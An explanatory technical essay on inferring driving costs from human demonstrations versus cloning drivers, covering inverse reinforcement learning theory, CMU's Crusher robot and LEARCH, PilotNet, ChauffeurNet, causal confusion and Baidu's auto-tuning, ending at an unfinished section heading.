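Suppose we apply the same formula to a car on a straight road that can either stay in its lane or leave it. The model has one cost for leaving the lane and another for hitting an obstacle.

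The demonstrations come from an empty road, where drivers stay in their lane 95% of the time. The odds of staying are 19 to 1, so exp(lane cost) = 19 and the lane cost is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. No path on an empty road hits anything, so the model predicts zero collisions, matching the demonstrations, whatever the collision cost is. Training therefore leaves the collision cost at its starting value, which is often zero.

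Suppose a truck has now stopped in the lane. With a collision cost of 0, staying in the lane has a cost of 0 and leaving it has a cost of 2.94, so the model swerves only 5% of the time, as often as it leaves the lane on an empty road. A planner that always takes the lowest-cost path would hit the truck every time.

Suppose the demonstrations also include a traffic cone in the lane, and 98% of drivers swerve around it. The odds of swerving are 49 to 1, so hitting the cone must cost ln 49 ≈ 3.89 more than leaving the lane, or about 6.84 in all. If the perception system reports both cones and trucks as "obstacle", hitting the truck gets the same cost, and the model swerves around it 98% of the time. If the system reports them as separate features, the extra demonstrations don't help, because hitting the truck still costs 0.

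An inferred cost function transfers to a new case only if the demonstrations show the relevant trade-off and the features describe the new case in terms that already have a cost. Driving on clear roads does not meet the first requirement, no matter how much of it is recorded.

In the example so far, copying would work just as well, because a cloned policy with "obstacle ahead" among its inputs would also learn from the cones to swerve 98% of the time. The inferred cost has an advantage over copying when familiar elements combine in a new way, such as when a second obstacle blocks the space beside the lane. Staying in the lane then costs 6.84 and leaving it costs 2.94 + 6.84 = 9.78, so the model stays 95% of the time. A planner that could also brake would do so, provided hard braking costs less than a collision. A clone that has learned only to swerve when something is ahead would steer into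 the second obstacle.

The cost of 6.84 is also somewhat doubtful, because it depends on how often drivers hit cones. If 99.9% had swerved, it would be about 9.85. If every driver had swerved, no finite cost would fit best, and the engineers' settings would determine the value. Using the same label for cones and trucks is also a problem, because people drive over a cone more readily than into a truck. Since the planner learned the cost of a collision from plastic cones, it would hit a truck rather than leave the lane for a ditch with a cost of 8.

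### When actions have different consequences

The truck is a new object on the same road and doesn't change how the car responds to its controls, but ice does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes these two kinds of change. A learned reward that yields the right optimal policies in one environment still yields them from a different starting point, but is not guaranteed to if the transition probabilities change.

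Suppose that on a dry road, hard braking stops the car nine times in ten and makes it skid once in ten. A driver's willingness to brake reveals at most the average cost of braking, say 1. A stop might cost 0 and a skid 10, or both might cost 1. On ice, where half the attempts end in a skid, braking would cost 5 on average under the first explanation and 1 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that when the training data leave open how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, and the new environment's dynamics differ in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained there.

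One remedy is to restrict the form of the cost, for instance by letting it depend only on the state, as Abbeel and Ng did. The other is to collect demonstrations under different dynamics, such as on wet and dry roads. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the reward stays the same and the dynamics differ in suitable ways, the demonstrations can determine the reward up to an added constant, which is enough for planning. It also shows that a single driver who adapts as conditions change could supply the demonstrations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner that can choose the dynamics needs few experiments, because the number grows only logarithmically.

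These results assume that the learned reward explains the experts' behavior exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case with two experts whose environments differ enough to identify the reward in principle. Both experts are nearly optimal under a learned reward, yet planning with that reward in a third environment gives very poor results. A learner with a finite number of recordings can obtain only a near fit like this.

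## 2005–2012: field trials of inferred cost functions

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well an inferred cost function works on a real vehicle when the recordings are few and imperfect. Their six-wheeled robot, Crusher, could cross steep slopes, ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation. The US defense research agency DARPA funded the work. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the task as driving safely from one point to another in the least time, with waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart.

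### Why hand-tuning failed

Early outdoor robots divided the ground into passable and impassable. In rough country most ground is passable at some risk, so Crusher's planner needed a cost for every patch. It had to decide, for example, how far to drive through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

At first the engineers wrote the cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors by hand. Over more than three years they made 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, not counting those they tried and dropped. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) puts the effort at hundreds of hours. Bagnell reports that no other piece of code took as many changes or as much work. The engineers also could not tell whether a cost function that worked could be much better. When Crusher drove over something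 it should have avoided, the fault could lie in perception, planning or the costs.

Other shortcuts did not solve the problem. Software can learn to label terrain as bush, rock or grass, but someone still has to decide how many meters of grass a robot should cross to avoid one meter of bush. A robot can also learn from its own experience which ground is impassable, but only by driving into obstacles.

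### LEARCH, step by step

The Crusher team used LEARCH, short for "learning to search". Like maximum margin planning, which it extends, it alternates between planning a route and correcting the costs. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe a more flexible way to make each correction:

1. The software labels patches that only the planner's route crosses +1 and patches that only the expert's route crosses −1.
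2. An ordinary regression model learns to predict these labels from the features of each patch, such as color, texture or height. The correction then also applies to similar ground elsewhere.
3. The software adds a fraction of the model's output to the logarithm of the cost, so ground that only the planner chose becomes more expensive and ground that only the expert chose becomes cheaper.

Working with the logarithm keeps every cost above zero, as many planners require, and lets costs differ by large factors.

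Suppose the straight route crosses six patches of grass and four of bush, while the expert takes a detour over fourteen patches of grass. If every patch costs 1, the straight route costs 10 and the detour 14, so the planner goes straight. Each round of training raises the log cost of bush by 0.2 and lowers that of grass by 0.2. After one round, the straight route costs 9.8 and the detour 11.5. After two, they cost 10.0 and 9.4, so the planner takes the detour. If we leave out the safety margin that LEARCH adds during training, learning stops there.

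Bush now costs 1.49 and grass 0.67. With these costs, the planner would drive through the bush if the detour were fifteen patches long, though the expert might have taken a detour of fifty. The demonstration shows only that bush costs at least twice as much as grass. To estimate the ratio more precisely, the software needs examples with longer detours, including some where the expert drives through the bush instead.

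### When the expert's path misleads

LEARCH assumes that some cost function would make the planner reproduce the expert's path, but often none exists. A driver may curve widely around a rock on uniform grass, where any positive cost for grass gives a tighter curve a lower total cost. The software then keeps lowering the cost of grass, which spoils what it learned from other examples. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues gave equal total weight to the corrections that raise costs and those that lower them, so that they cancel out on uniform ground. With paths that people had drawn, this gave clearly better results on new examples, but it made little difference with paths that a planner had generated.

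People also drive slightly too close to trees or too far from them. When an example path passes too close, the software learns too low a cost for trees. The team therefore let the software replace each example with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one illustration, this tripled the average cost of trees. Narrow corridors improved the match with new examples, but wide ones removed useful information.

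A recording also shows where the expert went, which can differ from what the expert planned. A driver who heads into a dead end and turns back on seeing it had a sensible plan at every moment, but in the recording the approach looks like a deliberate detour. To catch such cases, the software fitted a very flexible cost function to a single drive and discarded the moments that still fitted badly. In one test it discarded about 10% of the moments, and performance on other drives improved slightly.

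Silver and colleagues argue that discarded moments are unlikely to contain an important lesson, which seems optimistic for rare situations. If a driver swerves once for a hazard that the robot's sensors do not register, the swerve looks as inconsistent as a mistake, and the filter would remove the evidence that a feature is missing. Silver and colleagues do suggest that an engineer examine the discarded moments, which can reveal what perception or planning lacks.

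### Maps learned from satellite images

The team first applied LEARCH to overhead images, which Crusher used to plan far beyond the range of its sensors. An expert drew example routes on a satellite image, and the software learned a cost for every patch of the site. To score each cost map, the team measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the routes planned from it departed from routes that someone had drawn separately.

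On a site of about 60 square kilometers, Silver and colleagues report that the learned map's loss was 23% lower than the engineered map's. Ratliff and colleagues give raw losses for a site of that size of 0.551 for the learned map and 0.675 for the engineered one, a reduction of 18%. The 23% figure probably expresses the difference as a share of the learned map's loss. The person who drew the test routes had not worked directly on the costs for overhead data.

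A timed test on two square kilometers compared the engineered map with one that LEARCH learned from example routes. The engineered map took an expert 60 minutes (40 to label terrain and 20 to tune the costs) and had a loss of 0.56. Drawing the example routes took 12 minutes, and the learned map had a loss of 0.43. When LEARCH could use only the engineered map's five terrain classes, its loss was 0.52. So about a third of the improvement came from better costs for the same classes, and the rest came from details that the classes left out.

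Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) report in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* that Crusher had driven more than 300 kilometers in tests of the method by 2008. Its total with learned maps later passed 600 kilometers, driven under the sponsor's supervision on courses across the United States that were up to 20 kilometers long.

Crusher drove two courses with each map. On the first course it covered 6.63 kilometers with the learned map and 6.49 with the engineered one. The longer route had a lower total cost, 11,108 against 14,385, and a much lower peak cost, 23.6 against 264.5. On the second course the learned map again led to a slightly longer route, with a total cost of 17,942 against 21,220 and a peak of 100.2 against 517.9. A run on that course without any map had the highest total, 26,693, but its peak of 224.9 was less than half the peak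 with the engineered map. A wrong map can apparently lead a robot into worse ground than no map, though this is based on only one run.

The costs in these comparisons came from Crusher's onboard sensors and a cost function that engineers had tuned by hand over the years. The team trusted this function because the robot had driven well with it in many earlier experiments. The learned maps therefore did well by a hand-tuned standard, which is more convincing than a good score under their own learned costs.

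These trials tested generalization within a site more than across landscapes. To prepare for a test, the experts spent an hour or two drawing new example routes, whereas an engineered map took a day or two. The costs inferred from those routes then had to work on the rest of the site. No trial used costs from a wooded site to guide Crusher through a desert.

### Costs for the robot's own sensors

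Learning costs from onboard sensor data was harder, because the view changes as the robot moves and most of the route is still out of range. LEARCH treated each moment of a drive as a separate planning example, based on what the sensors had registered so far. Three safety operators drove Crusher by remote control in various places and weather. About three kilometers of driving, a few hours' work, was enough to train it. The team kept the raw sensor data so they could relearn the costs from the old drives after each change to the perception software.

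Crusher had a global planner, which found a route to the goal without considering how the vehicle turns, and a local planner, which chose a short maneuver the vehicle could carry out. The team learned one cost function for each planner. They learned a third after replacing the driver's recorded path with the most similar kind of maneuver available to the local planner that crossed low-cost ground and made progress toward the goal. They then compared all three with the hand-tuned function in more than 150 kilometers of driving.

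| Cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Switches between forward and reverse per meter | Safety stops in 295 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 8 |
| Learned for the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 16 |
| Learned for the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 10 |
| Learned for the local planner, with adjusted examples | 3.39 | 0.082 | 9 |

With the best learned version, Crusher drove faster and backed up less than with the hand-tuned one, and it put less strain on its motors and suspension. Its safety looked about equal, but the average rates that Silver and colleagues report imply only eight or nine stops with each version, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

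The most instructive result is the doubled number of stops in the second row. That cost function came from the same drives, on the same vehicle with the same sensors, but the team had fitted it to the global planner, and its obstacle costs were too low to make the local planner avoid obstacles. LEARCH had found costs that made one planner imitate the driver, but they did not describe the driver's goals in a way that any planner could use. This weakens the hope that inferred goals will transfer easily to a machine that moves differently. The failure also fits a common worry about wrong objectives, since Crusher drove faster and turned less while taking risks that its operators had to stop.

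### The missing comparison with cloning

All these trials compared learned costs with hand-tuned ones, and none ran a cloned policy on Crusher. Silver and colleagues argue that copying actions would not work because a cloned policy doesn't account for the consequences of its actions, and Crusher had to reach goals far beyond its sensors' 60-meter range. Bagnell also thinks a purely reactive controller is unlikely to make meaningful progress in such terrain.

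They are probably right about a clone that drives from waypoint to waypoint unaided. A fairer comparison would have used a clone that followed a planned route and copied the driver only in choosing how to get around nearby obstacles, with the same sensors and recordings. The closest test was the 2006 experiment with laser scans from a helicopter. A classifier that copied the teacher's moves did poorly in it, but the classifier's features were weak. The Crusher trials therefore show that engineers can save a great deal of work by replacing a hand-tuned cost function with an inferred one, but not that inferring costs works better than copying actions.

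### Footsteps, routes and maneuvers

Several teams taught the same small four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' LittleDog, to cross rocky ground. CMU's *Learning for Locomotion* project page describes monthly tests at a government facility. Even an expert struggles to choose every foothold for a whole crossing, so complete demonstrations were hard to give.

In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng therefore asked for two simpler kinds of advice, a rough path for the body and individual good footholds. The reward function had to score a suggested foothold higher than any other within reach. The reward for a body position was the average over the foot positions that could go with it, so both kinds of advice constrained the same reward weights.

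They first tested the method on simulated grids divided into 100 rooms, using 25 new grids for each evaluation. It outperformed ordinary apprenticeship learning when there were few examples but did worse when there were many. Using the method, the robot crossed terrain in 30 to 35 seconds, while the fastest team in public evaluations had needed 39 seconds on terrain of comparable difficulty.

Ratliff and colleagues used LEARCH to learn where LittleDog should step next from examples an expert gave by remote control. The software compared 961 possible footholds, using the shape of the ground and the robot's stability. It learned the expert's preference for cracks that hold a foot firmly, and its choices also looked sensible on flat ground. But the longer sequences over rocks that the researchers show were on the same terrain as the training examples.

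Later teams placed more emphasis on unfamiliar terrain. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues (2009), in *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates*, replaced hand-designed features with small height maps of the ground under a foot, and found that the learned preferences generalized better to unseen terrain. Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, had the robot cross terrain it had not encountered before the run, but they credited rapid replanning and recovery as well as learning, so it is hard to say how much the inferred costs contributed.

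Bagnell describes how the method that Ziebart and colleagues tested on taxi routes can also predict where a driver is going. If the driver passes the turn that most people would take to the airport, the airport becomes a less likely destination. The model combines such evidence with how common each destination is. Prediction is an easier test than driving because a wrong guess does not change where the taxi goes next.

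Crusher's costs applied to places, but drivers also have preferences about movements, such as how sharply to turn. In 2008 Pieter Abbeel and three colleagues learned costs of this kind for a robotic car in a parking lot. Silver and colleagues cite this work as a brief first look at the problem. The car's surroundings were similar in training and use, so the experiment tested how the car balanced familiar costs more than how it responded to unfamiliar events. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) returned to preferences about movements in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, again using hand-tuning as the baseline. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the learned preferences gave better driving than hand-tuning and took less of the expert's time.

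Abbeel also worked with Adam Coates and Andrew Ng on a helicopter that learned aerobatics from a human pilot. Bagnell calls the flying stunning, but groups the work with methods that learn fixed trajectories and how to stay on them when disturbed. Learning to repeat a loop in the wind does not teach a helicopter what to do when another aircraft crosses its path.

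## 2016–2021: deep networks trained to copy drivers

A planner like Crusher's could weigh only the features its engineers had designed. In the 2010s, deep neural networks became good at learning features from raw images, and many engineers went back to copying drivers. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) credit this progress in neural networks to large collections of labeled images and to graphics processors that greatly speed up training.

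The recordings were also easy to collect, since a car with a few cameras can log video and steering whenever someone drives it. Copying had looked much less promising a decade earlier. Researchers with DARPA funding had trained a small radio-controlled car called DAVE to steer from two cameras, and it averaged about 20 meters between crashes in cluttered surroundings.

### Camera images in, steering out

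In 2015, two of DAVE's developers joined the chipmaker NVIDIA and began again with a full-size car. Their network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. It received images from one forward-facing camera and output one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car drives straight. Training minimized the squared difference between this number and the driver's steering. Adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

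By late March 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data in sun, rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in one lane and included extra footage of curves so the network would not be biased toward driving straight.

Like Pomerleau, they had to create examples of recovering from errors, which a good driver never shows. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield, so the left and right cameras recorded roughly what the center one would have seen if the car had strayed to that side. Software simulated further shifts and rotations by treating the ground as flat, and changed the steering in each example to bring the car back on course within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot that drifted off a path after a few tens of meters when its network had trained only on sideways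 shifts. It stayed on the path once the training images also included views from a vehicle pointing the wrong way.

Before road tests, the team ran each network in a simulator that shifted recorded video to match the network's steering. Whenever the simulated car was more than a meter from the lane's center, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The score assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds:

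autonomy = (1 − 6 · interventions / elapsed seconds) · 100

In the simulator, ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. The score treats a drift on an empty road the same as a drift toward an oncoming truck. On the road, the team directly measured the share of time the car steered itself, which was about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover about every five minutes.

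The network sometimes reacted to things a human driver would ignore. For a demonstration at a Las Vegas trade show in 2017, the team trained it on recordings of the course made during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the fences and banners around the course changed. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems.

### Telling a clone where to turn

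At a fork, the same camera image can precede a left or right turn, depending on where the driver wants to go. If half the recorded drivers steer left and half steer right, driving straight at the divider gives the lowest squared error.

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), Codevilla, Müller and colleagues gave the network the missing information as a command: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. The driver indicated the command by pressing a button during training, and a route planner or passenger could supply it afterward. All commands shared the layers that processed the image, but each had its own final layers, so the network could not ignore the command.

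The training data were two hours of human driving in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In about 12 minutes of it, software pushed the steering off course at random moments. The network learned only from the driver's corrections, not from the pushes. The test was to reach destinations at least a kilometer away within a time limit, with these success rates:

| Training | Familiar town | New town |
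|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Direction to the destination instead of a command | 24% | 30% |
| Command | 88% | 64% |
| Command, without the 12 minutes of corrections | 56% | 22% |
| Command, without random changes to brightness, contrast and blur | 80% | 0% |

Tests with a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area gave similar results. The truck needed 0.67 interventions per run on a course with 14 intersections, compared with 8.67 when the training data contained no corrections.

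The network in the table's second row was always given the exact direction of its destination, yet it did little better than one given no information about where to go, and it eventually left the road on a shortcut toward the destination. Adding the goal as an input did not make the clone plan. The commands worked because a separate planner had already turned the goal into a series of turns. The task was easier than city driving, since the human driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs.

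### ChauffeurNet

Waymo trained a network to copy drivers using far more data in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018): nearly 30 million examples from expert drivers, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers removed segments where the car stood still for a long time. They also removed highway driving, because it requires seeing further ahead.

ChauffeurNet worked from a simple overhead picture that Waymo's perception system produced from the sensor data. The picture covered an area 80 meters on a side, extending 64 meters ahead of the car. It showed the lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. It also showed the past second of those road users' movement and the past eight seconds of the car's own. The network predicted the car's position at 0.2-second intervals over the next two seconds, and a controller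 turned this path into steering and acceleration. The overhead picture made it easy to create altered examples, which would be much harder with raw camera images.

Even with this help, plain copying was not enough. On a narrow street with a parked car, the clone would get stuck behind the car or hit it, although there was room to edge past. Bansal and colleagues made two main changes.

They first altered some of the recorded paths. The software took the middle point of a path, moved it by up to half a meter in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. Each example shows a car that has strayed and then returns. The team discarded curves that were too sharp to drive but kept those on which the car hit another car or left the road. The altered examples counted a tenth as much as real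 ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

They then added penalties to the training objective. For each predicted moment, the collision penalty was

(1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

Here W and H are the picture's width and height in pixels, and B is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel. Obj is 1 where the recording has another road user at that moment and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty grows as the car's predicted position overlaps more with other road users. A similar penalty applied to any part of the car outside the road. The altered examples created situations in which these penalties applied. The original recordings contained no collisions, so a network that copied them closely would hardly ever have incurred a penalty.

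With these penalties, ChauffeurNet combined imitation with a stated objective, although it did no reinforcement learning. Training compared its predicted path with the recorded positions of other road users, so they could not react to it.

Bansal and colleagues then added these ingredients one at a time and tested each version in closed-loop simulation, with 20 runs per situation. All versions could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. They differed in harder cases:

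| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after a displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
| Altered paths added | Collided about half the time | In the slower half of the runs |
| Penalties added | Collided about half the time | In the slower half of the runs |
| Penalties, with half the weight on copying | Collided about half the time | Always |
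| Penalties, with copying switched off in a random half of the examples | Collided in 10% of runs | Always |

The third row shows that adding the penalties did not solve the problem by itself, probably because some altered paths ran into other cars and the copying term still rewarded the network for following them. The car learned to pass only when training ignored that term in half the examples. Even then, one of the remaining penalties kept the car close to the shape of the demonstrated path, so it could change little besides its timing.

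With only twenty runs, a collision rate of 10% means two collisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that in some runs the car approached too fast for any driver to avoid the parked car. When the last version came up quickly behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half the weight on copying did better in that situation.

In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the pure clone predicted the driver's path more accurately than the final version, although it was a far worse driver. The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planners and could be too aggressive in rare situations. They expected that handling those situations better would require practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, a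 direction Waymo later took.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) looked for failures that remain even when the demonstrations are good. They collected 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator from a program that knew the exact position of everything in the town. In their NoCrash test, a run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision.

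Many of their cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never moved again. This happened because recordings of stops contain few examples of a driver starting to move. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait gives about 300 frames in which the car stands still and the driver leaves the accelerator alone, but only one or two in which the driver presses it while the car is still at rest. Staying put is therefore correct in more than 99% of these frames, so a policy trained on them can learn that a speed of zero means no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

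The team tested two networks, one trained on 10 hours of driving and the other on 100, in an empty town and weather that neither had seen. With more data, success fell from 91% to 55%, and runs that exceeded the time limit rose from 4% to 42%. Not every timeout is a failed restart, but runs in which the car had stood still without accelerating for at least eight seconds before the limit also became more common. Collisions with fixed objects fell slightly, from 5% to 3%, so the extra data produced a more cautious car that often failed to arrive.

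Success did not decline everywhere. It rose from 66% to 72% in the same new town under familiar weather, and stayed near 97% in the training town. With ten times the data, the share of red lights the car ran fell from 47% to 27% in the training town, but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town with new weather.

Codevilla and colleagues blame the data's lack of variety. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and more recordings mainly add more of these. Their cars even reacted better to common vehicle models and colors than to uncommon ones. Their data was an extreme case because all 100 hours came from one town with 2.9 kilometers of road. A real fleet that records ten times as much will usually also visit new places.

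As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual cues, such as free space ahead, instead of the speedometer. With 10 hours of data, success in the empty new town rose from 66% to 90%, but some cars still failed to restart.

The random seed used in training also had a large effect. The team trained the same network on the same data twelve times, changing only the seed, and success rates in traffic varied by up to 42%. One network ran into the backs of other cars, while another stopped too often and ran out of time. Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection reduced the variation to 4% in an empty town but only to 38% in dense traffic. Small differences between methods in this period therefore mean little unless researchers repeated the training several times.

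### When more input makes a worse driver

The inertia problem is an example of what de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call causal misidentification, in which a network treats something that accompanies the driver's action as its cause. They illustrate it with a network whose input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian ahead. A network trained without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better.

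The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this made the clone better at predicting the expert's moves on new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone given the car's past positions predicted the driver more accurately than one without them, but needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

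Bansal and colleagues described the same danger at Waymo. A network that sees the car's recent path can come to depend on the car already slowing down as its cue to stop at a stop sign. When the network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. They therefore hid the past path in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, including when they trained the purely imitative version they tested.

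In 2020, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* named this habit of repeating the previous action and proposed an adversarial training method that greatly reduced it on six simulated control tasks. The improvement was not significant with camera images as input, so the method left open the case that matters most for cars.

De Haan and colleagues tried to identify which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They trained one network with random sets of inputs hidden, so that it could act using any possible set of causes. To choose the right set, they either asked the expert about situations where the network's actions differed most between sets, or let the network act with different sets and compared the rewards. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger. But both methods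 use information that the recordings do not contain, and the second requires someone to define a reward.

NVIDIA's team found a subtler case in mid-2019, when its networks kept improving in the simulator but became less stable on the road. The simulator shifted recorded images as if the ground were flat, which distorted trees and lampposts. The distortion grew with the distance from the path that the human had driven, so a network could get back to that path by steering to reduce the distortion, without using the lane as a guide. This didn't work on real roads, where the images weren't distorted. The training data used the same image shifts as the simulator, so networks that relied on the distortion scored well in simulation and the tests didn't reveal the problem.

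To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the lane should stay in the middle in both replays. Networks trained on human paths often ended up more than half as far off center as the human had been. The team solved this by training on the center of the lane, as marked by human labelers, instead of the driver's path. The effect fell below 5%, and the car drove very well on the road. Drivers typically strayed about 20 centimeters from the center, so the network was now learning a path that people had judged correct, which differed slightly from the driver's.

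### Has scale cured these failures?

The best argument for scale in this period comes from the same NVIDIA system, PilotNet. Early versions, trained on a few hours of driving, went about 10 kilometers between takeovers on a New Jersey highway. By 2020, after a fleet of NVIDIA cars had recorded driving in the United States, Europe and Japan, the best version averaged about 500 kilometers between takeovers on highways, using one camera and no map. The team measured this progress in its simulator, but a real trip supports it. The car drove about 1,300 kilometers to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, with one takeover on the highway. The figures exclude places where highways split or merge.

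Data explains only part of this fiftyfold gain. A sharper image of the road far ahead increased the distance between failures by about half, and the lane-center labels also made an important difference. Bojarski and colleagues found that performance often leveled off as they added data, then rose again after they removed mislabeled examples. A plateau may therefore result from errors in the data rather than a limit of copying.

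Larger networks also helped, up to a point. In the 2019 NoCrash tests, the network from the 2017 work on commands completed 24% of its runs in the empty new town under new weather, while the deeper network with speed estimation completed 90%. When Codevilla and colleagues retrained the small network on their new data, it learned little except to stand still at traffic lights. An even deeper network did worse than the one that completed 90%.

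In theory, scale should also help. A clone that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the action changes, such as when the driver starts to brake. To predict better, it has to learn what triggers the change, and a larger network with more examples is more likely to learn this. But recording more of the same driving doesn't change the share of such moments, so mistakes there still add little to the average error, and training does little to correct them.

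Recent work suggests this imbalance persists. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images with a language model to predict a driving path. It lists "stops well but cannot resume" among the recurring failures of models trained to copy drivers. In the paper's data, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest about 2.8%.

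They gave these rare maneuvers more weight in training, up to 15 times that of ordinary driving before rescaling. They also trained the model to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The rate at which predicted paths crossed the stop line when the driver had stayed behind it fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. But the rate of false stops at green lights, where the model predicted a near standstill while the driver kept going, rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. When the driver was about to accelerate near a light or stop line, the average error over five seconds fell only from 1.09 to 1.02 meters. That was still about three times the error for a stationary car.

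Sudhakar and colleagues also varied the amount of data. When trained on about 70% of the data, their model matched the ordinary model trained on all of it on most measures, though not on false stops. Choosing what to emphasize can therefore make up for having somewhat less data. But every test was open loop, so none measured how often a car would fail to pull away. Given ChauffeurNet's reversed ranking, a small improvement in predicted paths is weak evidence of better driving.

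Other recent researchers also doubt that more data alone is enough. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoCA* that simple events dominate large driving datasets and that standard training favors them further. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) expect in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that returns from huge amounts of ordinary driving data will diminish rapidly, but they do not measure how quickly. They recommend choosing scenarios by risk, the model's uncertainty and difference from existing data.

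The evidence that scale helps is clearest for ordinary highway driving, where more and cleaner data accompanied far fewer takeovers. It is much weaker for restarting and rare events. In the 2019 tests, more data from a single town made restarting worse, and the 2026 results do not measure restarting on a moving car. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can emphasize a rare maneuver in the recordings but cannot supply one that no driver performed.

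## 2018–2025: inferred objectives in cars on public roads

Several companies kept a planner in the car to compare possible paths, and used recordings of human driving only to learn how to score them. Software can learn from these recordings that hitting a truck is bad, even if they contain no collisions. A driver following a truck could accelerate into it at any moment but doesn't, so the software can construct the path into the truck, compare it with the driver's path, and learn to score it as worse.

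### Baidu's automatic tuning

Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has a planner that picks the path with the best score. Engineers had to tune the parameters of such scores by hand, and testing a single set could take thousands of scenarios. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, automated this tuning with a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For each recorded scene, their software generated random alternatives to the driver's path. A small neural network scored all the paths from 21 features, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest obstacle, and training adjusted the network until the driver's path tended to score better than the alternatives.

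The software compared paths only within the same scene. If it had pooled highways and traffic jams, the network could have learned how the scenes differ instead of what makes a path good. The method also needed less computation than many older methods, which had to solve the planning problem again after every change to the scores.

The training data came from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. Fan and colleagues discarded stretches without obstacles or changes of speed, which show little about how heavily to penalize an obstacle. The rest yielded 2.8 billion comparisons between expert driving and random paths.

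Fan and colleagues applied the method only to the car's speed along a path chosen by another part of the planner. In more than 3,400 simulated cases, they compared it with a network that had learned to tell human driving from random driving across all scenes at once. Neither version collided, so the measured gain was in smoothness. The new version kept forward acceleration and braking below 4 m/s² 99.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other network. From April to July 2018, Baidu's cars drove more than 25,000 miles on roads with the tuned scores. Fan and colleagues call the performance good, but they give no takeover rate and don't compare it with hand-tuned scores or a cloned policy.

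Ranking the driver's path above random ones is also a fairly easy test. Many random paths brake for no reason or hit something, so a network can pass without having learned which of two sensible paths a driver would prefer.

### Uber's cost for every place and moment

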